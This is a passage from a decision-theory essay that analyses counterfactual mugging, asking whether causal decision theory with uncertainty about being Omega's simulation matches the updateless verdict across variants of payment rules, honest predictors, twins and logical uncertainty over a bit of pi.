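and CDT refuses. An expected 1.5 agents hear the request, and 1.5 times this amount is the −$0.50 that the policy is worth in advance. A commenter on *SUDT* made a similar correction in a related case, arguing that the agent is "only 1/1000 responsible for the decision" and should not reason as though it decided alone.

Running more simulations does not help Omega under this rule. With *n* simulations in the paying branch, the credence in being one of them is *n*/(*n* + 1), but each has only a 1/*n* chance of being picked. The gain from paying is therefore ($100 − $101)/(*n* + 1), which is negative for every *n*. The gain is the same if Omega pays a fraction of the reward equal to the fraction of simulated agents who pay.

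Now suppose Omega gives the reward only if both simulated agents pay. One simulated payment makes a difference only if the other agent also pays, so *d* = *q* and the gain in dollars is

2/3 × 100*q* − 1/3 × 101 = (200*q* − 101)/3.

An agent who expects to refuse loses about $33.67 by paying, so it has no reason to change. But an agent who is certain to pay gains $33 by paying, as the objection claims, because each simulated agent can rely on the other to pay and can correctly think that the whole $100 depends on its own choice. Paying and refusing are therefore both ratifiable, although always paying loses $0.50 on average. Paying with probability 0.505 is ratifiable too, because it leaves the agent indifferent. In advance, a policy of paying with probability *q* is worth 50*q*² − 50.5*q* dollars, so this third ratifiable policy is the worst one available, with an expected loss of about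 $12.75.

The third possibility is that one payment is enough. A simulated payment then matters only if the other simulated agent refuses, so *d* = 1 − *q* and the gain is

2/3 × 100(1 − *q*) − 1/3 × 101 = (99 − 200*q*)/3.

This is zero at *q* = 0.495. Below that probability the agent has a reason to pay more often, and above it a reason to pay less often, so paying with probability 0.495 is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy in advance. The chance that at least one of two simulated agents pays is 1 − (1 − *q*)², so the policy is worth

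0.5 × 100 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²) − 0.5 × 101*q* = 49.5*q* − 50*q*²

dollars, which reaches a maximum of about $12.25 at *q* = 0.495. An agent with this policy hands over the $101 in slightly less than half of the games in which the coin falls tails, but collects $100 in about three quarters of those in which it falls heads. Here the objection is wrong to assume that a willingness to pay must lose money.

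| Omega gives the reward if | Gain from paying for an agent who expects to refuse | Gain from paying for an agent who expects to pay | Ratifiable probabilities of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| one simulated agent, picked at random, pays | −$0.33 | −$0.33 | 0 |
| both simulated agents pay | −$33.67 | +$33.00 | 0, 0.505 and 1 |
| at least one simulated agent pays | +$33.00 | −$33.67 | 0.495 |

In all three cases, the policy that is best in advance is ratifiable, so the objection does not refute the claim that CDT matches the updateless verdict. But when Omega requires both payments, a causal agent who has settled on paying will keep losing money and see no reason to stop.

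The same rule can also make refusing ratifiable at Nesov's original stakes of $100 and $10,000. If both simulated agents must pay, the gain from paying is (20,000*q* − 100)/3 dollars. An agent who is certain to refuse would lose $33.33 by paying, so refusing is ratifiable too. Once *q* exceeds half a percent, paying is better. The same problem arises in transparent Newcomb with two displays.

### Agents who cannot randomise

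The results change if the agent cannot randomise. Two exact simulations of such an agent always agree, so Omega gives the reward in the same circumstances under all three rules. Paying loses $0.50 on average under each rule, while refusing breaks even. An updateless agent can therefore ignore the rule and refuse.

CDT's advice depends on what Omega would do if the simulations disagreed, because CDT considers what would happen if one simulated agent departed from the policy while the other kept to it. If one simulated payment is enough for Omega to give the reward, an agent who expects to pay has a reason to refuse, and an agent who expects to refuse has a reason to pay, so neither policy is ratifiable without randomisation. This dependence seems a real weakness in CDT, because the agent may be certain that the simulations will never disagree.

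Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) gives an example in which this kind of reasoning goes wrong without a predictor or a coin toss. Experimenters wake Sleeping Beauty on three days, erasing her memory each time, and on each day she presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she is sure that her choices on the other two days match each other. If they are both Left, pressing Right today raises her payment from $200 to $300. If they are both Right, pressing Right today raises it from nothing to $100. She therefore presses Right every day and receives $100, although always pressing Left would have paid her $200.

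Nobody disputes that Beauty should give each day a credence of 1/3, so her loss does not come from a mistaken credence. Conitzer also describes a variant in which a wrong credence earns more. There is a 99 percent chance that Beauty is playing the game above, and a 1 percent chance that she gets $100 for each press of Left. If she mistakenly reverses these probabilities, she presses Left every day and earns more than someone who has them right. Conitzer compares her to a roulette player who wins a bet based on a false belief about the wheel.

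This is a good reason not to treat the $101 objection as a refutation of thirding. A halfer who follows CDT avoids the losing policy when Omega requires both payments. With a credence of 1/2 in being simulated, the gain from paying is 50*q* − 50.5 dollars, which is negative for every *q*. But this halfer also refuses when one payment is enough, and so misses the $12.25. The halfer refuses in both cases because halfing gives the simulations too little weight for paying to seem worthwhile, and refusing is right only in the first case.

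### A simulation that has no effect

The reader who raised the $101 objection also described a case in which Omega predicts the agent's choice without creating anyone conscious. The agent's friend Bill, who has no money and no influence over Omega, runs the only simulation. If the coin lands on the side where Omega may give a reward, Bill simulates the agent hearing the request. The reader thought the simulation argument would then recommend paying, simply because Bill had made the agent unsure whether it was real.

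The argument's proponent replied that it would not. At Yudkowsky's stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the agent is equally likely to be real and lose $1,000 by paying, or to be Bill's simulation, whose payment earns nothing. Paying therefore loses an expected $500, so a causal agent refuses despite its uncertainty about being simulated. The reader answered that, if Omega is never wrong, a simulated agent who pays can be certain of the reward, and that it hardly matters whether the payment causes it. But this is a reason to give up CDT, since the payment is only evidence of a prediction that Omega makes independently. An updateless agent does pay, because the policy is worth an expected $499,500 whether or not Bill simulates anyone.

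The reader then changed the case so that there was no simulation at all. In the paying branch, Bill receives the real agent's winnings, if there are any, and asks for the $1,000 in a perfect imitation of Omega. If the agent pays, Bill returns the payment together with the winnings. The real agent now hears the request on either outcome and cannot tell them apart. If we assume that Bill keeps the winnings when the agent refuses, an agent who expects to pay has a causal reason to do so, worth

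0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

An agent who expects to refuse should conclude that Bill has no winnings to return. Paying him would achieve nothing, and paying Omega would cost $1,000, so refusing is ratifiable as well. CDT needs the agent to be uncertain which branch it is in and to have a choice that makes a difference there. A simulation is only one way to meet these conditions.

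### When thirding and halfing disagree

An ineffective simulation can still change the verdict if it affects how the agent divides its credence. Suppose Omega runs one simulation whichever way the coin falls, and always tells the simulated agent that it fell tails. If the coin really did fall tails, Omega ignores the simulation and asks the real agent for $150. If it fell heads, Omega gives the real agent $100 provided that the simulated agent paid. An agent who hears the request could be in any of three positions:

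| Position | Effect of paying | Credence by thirding | Credence by halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, and the coin fell heads | +$100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Simulated, and the coin fell tails | $0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Real, and the coin fell tails | −$150 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The expected number of agents in each position is 1/2, so thirding treats the positions equally. Halfing gives all of the heads share to the one agent who hears the request there, and splits the tails share between two. CDT then gives

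thirding: 1/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $150 ≈ −$16.67

halfing: 0.5 × $100 − 0.25 × $150 = +$12.50.

The thirder refuses and the halfer pays. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $150 = −$25, so an updateless agent refuses. The halfer therefore loses $25 a game on average, despite believing that each payment is worth making. Multiplying the thirder's expected value for paying by 1.5, the expected number of agents who hear the request, also gives −$25, as expected from a general proof.

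The two rules agreed when Omega ran its only simulation on heads, because exactly one agent heard the request on each outcome and neither outcome's credence had to be split. Here, the extra simulation on tails takes half of the credence that halfing would otherwise give to the real agent, so the real agent's loss counts for half as much as it should compared with the possible reward. A halfer who follows CDT will therefore pay whenever the reward is more than half the price, which is a mistake if the reward is less than the full price. At Nesov's stakes the reward is a hundred times the price, so the agent should pay under either rule.

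Extra simulations on heads have the opposite effect. Suppose Omega runs two simulations on heads and none on tails, acts on one picked at random, and lowers the price to $80 for a reward of $100. Before the coin is flipped, a policy of paying has an expected value of $10. A thirder pays, expecting to gain 2/3 × 1/2 × $100 − 1/3 × $80 ≈ $6.67. A halfer calculates 1/2 × 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $80 = −$15 and refuses, despite the policy's positive expected value.

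Not every halfer makes these mistakes. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post on how beliefs of this kind should guide action, distinguishes the version of halfing in the table from one that also counts agents who do not hear the request. Suppose the real agent is awake and waiting when the coin lands heads. Then only one agent hears the request on heads, but both hear it on tails, so this second kind of halfer moves from even odds to 2 to 1 in favour of tails. That gives each of the three positions a credence of 1/3, and the halfer refuses. This result would not hold if Omega kept the real agent asleep until after deciding about the reward.

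Conitzer shows the same conflict in an ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty receives $3 for pressing Left on her single waking after heads, and $2 for pressing Right on each of her two wakings after tails. A halfer who follows CDT values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she always presses Left. But always pressing Right earns $2 on average, while always pressing Left earns $1.50. Conitzer does not think this settles the dispute, because a halfer can deny that Beauty, once awake, should still care about what she would have expected to earn beforehand. This reply is consistent, but someone who adopted simulation uncertainty to derive the updateless verdict from CDT cannot use it.

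Halfers usually avoid such losses by adopting EDT instead. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) pair CDT with a general form of thirding and EDT with a general form of halfing. An EDT agent treats its own payment as evidence that every agent in its situation pays. In the $150 case, a halfer using EDT expects paying to lose $150 on tails, whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. Paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $150 = −$25, so the halfer refuses.

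EDT combined with thirding produces exactly the calculation in the $101 objection. It assigns a credence of 2/3 to being simulated, then counts the full $100 as the result of paying in either simulation, because each payment is evidence of the other. The second simulation thus counts twice, once in the credence and once in the value of paying. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses this charge of double counting and rejects it as a reason to give up thirding, calling it "bizarrely ad hoc" to adjust one's beliefs about the world to suit a theory of how to act, particularly for someone who is unsure which theory is right.

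## Agents who know they are not the simulation

A causal agent pays only if it thinks it may be one of Omega's simulations, however many Omega runs. But some agents have good reason to rule this out, either because they trust Omega completely or because they can see something a simulated agent would not.

### An Omega who never lies

An Omega who never says anything false to anyone, simulated or not, cannot tell a simulated agent in the branch where Omega pays that the coin came up tails. An agent who trusts Omega completely and hears "tails" therefore knows that it is real, and CDT recommends refusing to pay. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's payoff should take the option with the highest payoff. This principle also recommends refusing.

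Updateless reasoning still recommends paying, because an honest Omega can predict the agent's response in some other way, perhaps by proving from the agent's decision procedure what it would do. The policy of paying therefore still has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin is tossed.

The simulated agent in Newcomb's problem is also told something false, that the predictor has already made its prediction, but rewording can fix this. The predictor could say that either it is now simulating the agent to find out what it will do, or it has already done so and the agent is real. This is true for both the simulated and the real agent, neither learns which one it is, and one-boxing is still better by $499,500. Omega could similarly say, "Either the coin came up tails or you are a simulation." The agent's credence in being simulated would then be one half, and CDT would recommend paying. But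 the original problem is difficult because Omega tells the agent how the coin fell, and this statement does not. Omega might also toss a second coin inside the simulation until it came up tails, and truthfully report that result. *Counterfactual Mugging* presumably excludes this, since it rules out word-twisting.

Complete trust can also be a mistake. Suppose Omega misleads its simulations, but the agent is certain that it never would. The simulated agent is equally certain, so both believe they are real and both refuse. In expectation, half of the agents who hear the request are wrong about this, and the policy of refusing forgoes $4,950. One can blame this loss on the false belief rather than on CDT. If Omega really is honest, however, the agent's belief is correct, and CDT still recommends refusing.

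### Who else hears "you are real"

Suppose Omega adds the words "you are real" when it asks for the money. How much the agent learns from this depends on whether a simulated agent would hear it too. Let *f* be the probability that a simulated agent hears the same words, and suppose the real agent always does. Under thirding, an agent who hears them has credence *f*/(1 + *f*) in being the simulation. This is zero if no simulated agent hears the words and one half if every simulated agent does, in which case the words carry no information.

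It is not obvious how Omega could forecast the response to words that only the real agent hears. Suppose it simulates the agent hearing the request alone. An agent who knows this can pay when it hears only the request, because it is then the simulation, and refuse when it also hears "you are real". It then receives $10,000 on heads, because its simulation paid, and keeps its $100 on tails. Before the coin toss, this policy is worth $5,000, which is $50 more than paying in both situations. CDT and the updateless verdict both favour it. Omega's forecast that the real agent would pay is false, because the simulated agent never heard "you are real".

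They also agree if the simulated agent sometimes hears the words and Omega acts on what that agent does. A policy of paying after hearing them is then better, when judged in advance, if 0.5 × *f* × $10,000 is more than 0.5 × $100, which means *f* is above 1 percent. CDT gives the same condition because the factor 1/(1 + *f*) appears on both sides of its comparison and cancels.

CDT and the updateless verdict disagree only if Omega can forecast the response to "you are real" without simulating anyone who hears it. Even a perfect predictor may be able to do this, though some people doubt it because a perfect forecast seems to require running a model of the agent. A programmer can see that a function will return 42 without working through a long loop whose result the function never uses. The programmer has arguably still modelled the part that matters, but for Omega that part may be only a few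 steps of reasoning, too little to be someone who hears the words.

### Twins in different shoes

Two agents may also choose alike even though each can see which one she is. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma that Cooper and colleagues describe, suppose one twin wears red shoes and the other blue, and each can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for herself. They reason so similarly that both will send the money or both will keep it. A policy of sending is therefore worth $1,000,000 to each, and a policy of keeping $1,000. But the twin in red can see that she is not the twin in blue. Her choice has no effect on her sister's, and keeping the $1,000 makes her richer whatever her sister does. The twin in blue reasons the same way, so each ends up with $1,000.

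A simulated agent has a reason to pay that the real agent lacks, so if the words "you are real" let each know which she is, they choose differently, and the real agent benefits. The colour of a twin's shoes also lets her know which twin she is, but it gives her no reason that her sister lacks. She can therefore be sure who she is without becoming any less likely to choose as her sister does.

Cooper and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the things an agent thinks it might be and the things whose behaviour it thinks depends on its policy. The twin in red thinks she can only be herself, but believes her sister's choice is correlated with hers. The same mismatch arises with an honest Omega, because the forecast depends on the agent's policy but the agent knows that it is not the forecast.

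Other visible differences may weaken the dependence. If one twin sees a light indicating that her sister has already chosen, she might think of her sister's choice as settled and keep the money, while the sister, who saw no light, sends it. Whether their choices are still correlated then depends on the twins' psychology and cannot be worked out from decision theory.

### What a small doubt can achieve

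An agent might accept all this but reply that nobody is ever completely certain of being real. For a request of $100 and a reward of *R*, CDT recommends paying if the agent's credence *c* in being the simulation satisfies

*c* × *R* > (1 − *c*) × $100.

This gives a threshold of about 1 percent for a reward of $10,000, as before, but about 48 percent for a reward of $110. An updateless agent pays in both cases, since even with the smaller reward, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $110 − 0.5 × $100 = $5.

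Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *d* that Omega simulates it and misleads the simulation, and that otherwise Omega is honest and predicts equally well by other means. The real agent hears "tails" with probability 1/2 either way, and a simulated agent hears it with probability *d*/2. After hearing "tails", the agent's credence that it is the simulation is therefore *d*/(1 + *d*), and CDT recommends paying when *d* × *R* is more than $100.

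| Reward on heads | Value of a policy of paying | Credence in being the simulation needed for CDT to recommend paying | Probability that Omega simulates needed for CDT to recommend paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,950 | 1.0% | 1% |
| $1,000 | $450 | 9.1% | 10% |
| $200 | $50 | 33.3% | 50% |
| $110 | $5 | 47.6% | 91% |

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Omega simulates it. If the reward is $10,000, paying gains about $381 in expectation, so CDT agrees with the updateless verdict. If the reward is $110, paying loses $90 in expectation, so CDT disagrees with the updateless verdict, even though Omega's accuracy and the agent's beliefs are the same.

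The difference arises because a causal agent weights the reward by the probability that its choice causes it, which here is 5 percent, whereas an updateless agent counts the whole reward. When the reward is a hundred times the payment, 5 percent of it still exceeds the payment, so the causal agent pays. But it pays only when the reward is above $2,000, while an updateless agent pays whenever the reward is above $100. If the causal agent's doubt falls to one chance in a thousand, the reward has to exceed $100,000, and with no doubt, it never pays. A small doubt can therefore lead it to the right answer in a particular version of the problem, but not for the updateless agent's reason.

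Some doubts about Omega's honesty give an agent a reason to keep its money. The agent may suspect that it is talking to an ordinary swindler who tossed no coin and has no $10,000 to give, which is probably a more natural suspicion than being inside a simulation.

### Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that uncertainty about who one is cannot save CDT, because the simulation argument needs a special kind of agent and leaves out many of the cases in which CDT goes wrong. He accepts the argument's arithmetic in Newcomb's problem. For an agent 99 percent confident of one-boxing in either position, he calculates that one-boxing is worth $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505, the usual difference of $499,500. He also agrees that an agent who expects to one-box has no reason to change its mind.

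One objection is that a simulated agent that cares only about itself has no reason to one-box. A defender can insist that it *should* care about the real agent. Carlsmith replies that this criticises the agent's values, which decision theories usually take as given. He is willing to accept that CDT recommends one-boxing to agents who care about the real person, but asks what it offers those who don't.

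He then describes two perfect copies of an AI system, far apart and receiving identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000, and each wants money only for itself. Neither knows which copy it is, but this uncertainty makes no difference, because sending the million costs either copy $1,000 and benefits only the other. If the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other will send the money, then under CDT the expected value of sending is $10,000 and that of taking is $11,000. The copies cannot choose differently from each other, so both end up with $1,000 when both could have had $1,000,000.

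Carlsmith next removes the uncertainty by giving the copies different coloured hats, or different goals, with one wanting to create flourishing utopias and the other paperclips, so that each knows exactly who it is. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices are sufficiently correlated and cooperation benefits both enough. Similarly, he doubts that one-boxing is right only when the predictor uses a simulation, and not when it studies the agent's genes or observes many people like the agent.

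His last objection is that the simulation argument does not give his reason for one-boxing. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money as often as he likes and finding the opaque box full whenever he takes only that box. By the time the money is real, he expects one-boxing to bring him a million and two-boxing a thousand, without having needed to wonder whether he is a simulation.

This last point will do little to persuade people who accept the simulation argument. Carlsmith also concedes that a predictor who was right every time, even when someone practising with play money chose on a whim, would plausibly need an extremely detailed model of that person. The practice runs are therefore most convincing when the agent has most reason to think it might be simulated.

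The twins are a more serious problem. Carlsmith finds it absurd to defect against a perfect copy. A causal theorist may disagree, but the case still shows that CDT and the updateless verdict differ. A policy of sending the money is worth $1,000,000, a policy of taking it is worth $1,000, and CDT recommends taking it. One can hold that each copy acts rationally in unfortunate circumstances, as causal theorists say about two-boxers, but that means giving up on deriving the updateless verdict from CDT.

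### Soares's reply

In a reply to Carlsmith, Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, agrees that the perfect copies are enough to refute CDT. Carlsmith finds it very strange that an agent can, in effect, decide what another body does light years away, but Soares thinks this seems strange only if "you" refers to one of the two bodies. When both have had exactly the same experiences, he believes there is no further fact about which of them is you. In his view, you are in both places, so both bodies move when you act. He compares this to the moment before someone looks at the result of a quantum coin toss, when it makes no sense to ask whether they are already the person who will see heads.

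If Soares is right, the simulation argument also needs restating. Neal compared the agent to someone who doesn't know which generation of a family they belong to, and who therefore has a fact to discover. On Soares's view, an agent whose experiences match the simulation's has no fact to discover about which one it is, so a credence of one half in "being the simulation" can't measure its ignorance. The agent might still use that credence to weigh the effects of acting in two places.

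Copies with different hats or different aims do not have the same experiences, so Soares appeals to the decision procedure they share, which is much smaller than a mind. He imagines playing a stag hunt with Carlsmith, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a hare alone. Both recognise the game, make the same short calculation and hunt the stag. Soares says that the calculation controls both their actions and that neither player controls the other. If they instead had to draw pictures that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same thing, they would probably draw different things, because much more of each person's mind would affect the result. Carlsmith answers that he could still feel some control over a player who predicted him well, but he suspects they mainly disagree about how to describe the case.

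Unlike simulation uncertainty, this explains cooperation between agents who know who they are. But the agent is no longer following CDT, because it considers what would happen if the calculation had a different result wherever anyone performs it, including places its own act cannot affect.

Soares also denies that agents who reason this way pass up guaranteed payoffs. If a driver predicts accurately, nobody who refuses to pay ever gets to town, so keeping the money once in town is not really an option. He extends this argument to fallible drivers by dividing the problem into cases. A driver who reasons correctly 95 percent of the time and otherwise guesses at random is right 97.5 percent of the time. Everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should keep the money if the driver guessed. If the driver reasoned correctly, refusing to pay contradicts the hitchhiker's being in town. This division into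 cases resembles the model in which a driver sometimes simulates and sometimes tosses a coin, but does not require a simulation.

Carlsmith suggested that a critic could deny that someone in town would be dying in the desert if they refused to pay. Soares accepted this as a legitimate objection to his position, unlike the charge that he turns down a certain gain.

Even if this argument works for the hitchhiker, it gives no reason to pay an honest Omega. An agent can refuse after tails without contradiction, because even a perfect Omega asks both payers and refusers for $100 when the coin lands tails. Believing that its calculation determines both Omega's forecast and its own act does not give the agent a reason to pay either, because the forecast affects its money only on heads, and it knows the coin landed tails. To have a reason to pay, the agent must also still give weight to heads, an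 outcome it knows did not occur. In Newcomb's problem, the belief about its calculation can be enough for an agent to one-box.

### Identifying with whatever decides alike

A causal theorist can restore the match by allowing that an agent could be anything that behaves exactly as it does, not only something that shares its evidence. Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies, which observe everything the agent observes, from decision-theoretic copies, which need only act as it does in all relevant situations. Their framework deliberately treats both kinds alike, so an agent may give credence to being in a position where it would see something different.

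The twin in red shoes would then give credence of one half to being whatever determines her sister's choice. If she counts only the money that the twin in red receives, sending the million is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

An agent facing an honest Omega would likewise assign a credence of one half to being Omega's forecast. Paying is then better than refusing by $4,950 when the reward is $10,000 and by $5 when it is $110, so the agreement no longer depends on the stakes.

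But these credences are hard to reconcile with the agent's other beliefs. The twin in red can see her shoes and knows that her sister's are blue. If she is certain of both facts, her credence that she is her sister must be zero. The agent facing Omega has the same problem, because Omega uses its forecast only if the coin comes up heads. To suppose that it is the forecast in the heads branch, the agent must give some credence to heads while fully accepting Omega's word that the coin came up tails. If the one half is instead treated as a weight that makes the calculation come out right, it is not a belief that justifies the choice.

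The calculation for the twins also makes the questionable assumption that the red-shoed twin's money counts even in the position where she is supposed to be her sister. A simulated agent might plausibly care about the person it was copied from, but the twin in blue is a separate person who wants money for herself. If we judge each position by the interests of whoever is in it, sending the million loses $1,000 in both, as it does for Carlsmith's selfish copies.

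It is also unclear what counts as deciding alike. If making the same calculation is enough, two strangers in a stag hunt would each have to take seriously the possibility of being the other. An agent would need a rule that covers imperfect copies, encrypted simulations and simple formulas that happen to give the right answer. Cooper and colleagues also allow for a counterpart whose equivalent acts have different names, so the agent may have to match its options to the counterpart's before it can tell whether they act alike.

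In the original simulation argument, the agent first asks who it might be and then works out what its choice would cause. An agent who identifies with anything that decides as it does must instead start from the correlation between its choice and other things in the world, and infer from that who it might be. EDT treats the same correlation as a direct reason to one-box. A causal theorist who rejects the correlation as a reason for acting needs to explain why it is a better reason for believing that one is a twin in a different situation.

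## Counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi

An agent who hears that a coin fell tails can still suppose that it fell heads, since a coin can fall either way. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to his original post, Nesov replaces the coin with a decimal digit of pi, and Omega asks for money if the digit is even. The problem is slightly simpler with a binary digit, or bit. Omega asks the agent for $100 if a certain bit of pi is 0. If the bit is 1, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay if the bit were 0.

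An agent who has not worked out the bit has *logical uncertainty*: it is unsure of something that follows from what it already knows. If it gives 0 and 1 equal credence, a policy of paying seems worth $4,950, as with the coin. But if the bit is 0, it could not have been 1, so the branch in which Omega pays is mathematically impossible. Nesov wants to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different.

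The problem depends on how the bit is chosen. One reader objected that Omega could look up the bit first and make the offer only when it would collect the payment. Nesov replied that Omega is not trying to win, and that its decision to make the offer does not depend on the answer. But if the position of the bit is drawn at random, the draw works like a coin toss. If Omega draws a position where the bit is 1, it can simulate the agent being asked about another position, where the bit is actually 0. The simulated agent can check that bit and find no error, because it is mistaken only about which position Omega drew. To make the mathematics matter, we can assume that everyone knows the position in advance and that whoever chose it did not know the bit.

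### An agent who cannot calculate the bit

If the agent can't calculate the bit, the simulation argument works as it did for the coin. If the bit is 1, Omega simulates the agent and tells the simulation that the bit is 0. In a comment on Nesov's post, Wei Dai noted that there is an objective answer to what an agent would do if *told* that the bit is 0. Omega only has to run the agent's program with that statement as input.

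An agent who hears the request and knows nothing else about the bit therefore assigns equal probability to being real and being simulated, and its expected gain from paying is $4,950.

One objection to the credence of one half is that, in standard probability theory, anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them, including every bit of pi. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raised this, and another answered that the even split is consistent with what the agent has worked out so far. A third imagined an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, so that not knowing the fact feels exactly like not knowing the answer. Applying CDT doesn't require settling this question. It requires only a credence, and an agent who would accept a bet at even odds on either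 value has one.

### An agent who calculates before answering

Suppose the agent can calculate the bit after hearing the request. If the bit is 1 and Omega runs a faithful simulation, the simulated agent finds 1 and realises that what it was told is false. It then knows that it is the simulation and that paying will earn the real agent $10,000. An agent who finds 0 knows that it is real and keeps its $100.

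One commenter on the same post proposed a program that pays only if its calculation returns the favourable value. Against a faithful simulation, this program does better than one that always pays. But Nesov's Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the bit were 0. It finds the part of the agent's program that calculates the bit and replaces the result with 0, so the simulated agent finds 0 even though the bit is 1. The table gives the value of each policy when 0 and 1 are equally likely.

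| Policy of an agent who calculates the bit | Faithful simulation | Simulation with a falsified result |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay when asked | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on finding 1 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Pay only on finding 0 | −$50 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

CDT with simulation uncertainty agrees with the best policy in both columns. If Omega falsifies the result, an agent who finds 0 has learned nothing about whether it is real or simulated, because it would find 0 either way. Dai described the agent as uncertain about its own source code. It cannot tell whether it has its original program or the altered one, so it should act as if it did not know the bit.

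If Omega's alteration succeeds only with probability *s*, and otherwise the simulated agent finds 1 and pays, the case is like the one in which a simulated agent sometimes hears the words "you are real". CDT and the updateless verdict both favour paying on 0 if *s* is above 1 percent.

### What Omega would have to change

Dai doubted that the question Nesov's Omega asks has an answer. He considered replacing the digit of pi with the number 0. Omega would then have to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd, and the answer would depend on how Omega was programmed. An agent that knew Omega's program would change its own to get the reward. Dai concluded that if a decision theory has to handle such problems, no agent can be sure that it will never want to replace its decision procedure.

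Nesov answered that a digit of pi is easier to isolate than the evenness of a small number, because everything the agent knows about the digit may come from one procedure. Omega can change that procedure's output without making the rest of the program contradictory. Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone using ordinary decimal multiplication gets 38, but a computer working in binary might never multiply 3 by 3. Nesov asked which "3 × 3" the reader meant. The reader's question has an answer only if it specifies where in a particular system the fact is changed.

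A capable agent may have no single place where Omega could make the change. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers a reasoner that uses every fast method of calculation, including encrypted ones, approximations by random sampling, and programs that constantly check themselves for errors. To make all of these methods return the wrong bit, Omega would have to falsify more and more of mathematics. If it falsifies only the obvious calculations, the reward depends on which methods the agent uses. Suppose the bit is 1 and two agents both pay only if they find 1. One uses an encrypted method that Omega overlooks, so its simulation finds 1 and pays, which earns the reward. The other uses a textbook method, so its simulation finds 0 and earns nothing. The post regards this as an unfair problem because it rewards agents for how they think rather than what they do.

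The right choice under CDT depends on the same details. An agent who finds 0 and knows that its method would escape Omega's changes can be sure that it is real and should refuse, whereas an agent using the textbook method should pay.

### An agent who already knows the bit

Finally, suppose the agent calculated the bit last week, found 0, and trusts the result. Omega has no reason to simulate anyone if the bit is 0, so the agent can be a simulation only if the bit is 1 and the agent miscalculated or has a false memory of the calculation. An agent certain of its result therefore gives no credence to being simulated, and CDT recommends refusing.

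An agent who is less than certain needs a credence of more than 1 in 101 that it is the simulation, as in the coin version. Whether it can have that much doubt depends on the source of the doubt. Take ordinary mistakes first, and suppose that Omega simulates the agent faithfully. If the agent gets the bit wrong one time in a hundred, an agent who has found 0 has a 1 percent credence in being the simulation, and paying is better by

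0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1.

If the agent repeats the calculation by an independent method with the same error rate and finds 0 again, the reward would have to be above $980,100 to justify paying. With a single method that fails once in a million times, the reward would have to be almost $100 million. Few agents who have checked their arithmetic can therefore justify paying at Nesov's stakes on the grounds that they might have made a mistake.

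Deliberate interference is different, because Omega can falsify the second calculation as easily as the first. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2 percent chance that Omega predicts by simulating people and falsifying their results and memories, and that otherwise it predicts equally well without a simulation. After hearing the request, an agent who remembers finding 0 should have a credence of 0.02/1.02, or just under 2 percent, in being the simulation. Its expected gain from paying is then about $98. However carefully it did the calculation, this agent can be only 98 percent sure that the bit is 0. If it was more confident before Omega's offer, the offer should have lowered its confidence.

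This doubt is stranger than the one in the coin version. A person who doubts Omega's report about a coin doubts one statement about an event they did not see. They can do so without questioning their other beliefs, and they have no reason to do so if they know that Omega never lies. Honesty is less of a safeguard for the bit of pi, because Omega can say nothing about its value and leave the simulated agent to calculate a false result. The agent must then doubt its own reasoning, which it also relies on to work out that paying is worth $98. It has to suppose that Omega would falsify the bit but not that calculation. This is just about believable for a remote bit of pi, which has little to do with anything else the agent knows, but it would be much harder to believe if Omega asked for the money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4.

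### Whether calculations count as evidence

In the coin version, hearing "tails" is clearly evidence that an updateless agent disregards, but it is unclear whether the result of a calculation is evidence too. If it is, an updateless agent still treats both values of the bit as equally likely after calculating it, and pays. If it isn't, the agent can use all the mathematics it knows when it compares policies, so once it has calculated that the bit is 0, it values a policy of paying at −$100. CDT's refusal to pay therefore matches the updateless verdict only on the second view.

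The main argument for setting the result aside is about designing a successor. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagines an AI that cannot calculate the bit but has to write a program that can. The program will face Omega, and the AI will receive the proceeds. Deciding whether the program should pay is like deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 on one value and loses $100 on the other. The AI should take the bet, so it will write a program that pays even when the value of the bit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an account of ideas from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the difficulty using a "stupid" agent and a "smart" one. It seems that the stupid agent should pay and the smart one should refuse, but a stupid agent who designs a smart one will want it to pay.

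The argument assumes that the program's only options are to pay or to refuse. Against an Omega that runs faithful simulations, the AI should write a program that calculates the bit and pays only if it finds 1, which is worth $50 more. So the argument supports ignoring the calculation only if Omega falsifies the result or otherwise asks what the program would do if the bit were 0.

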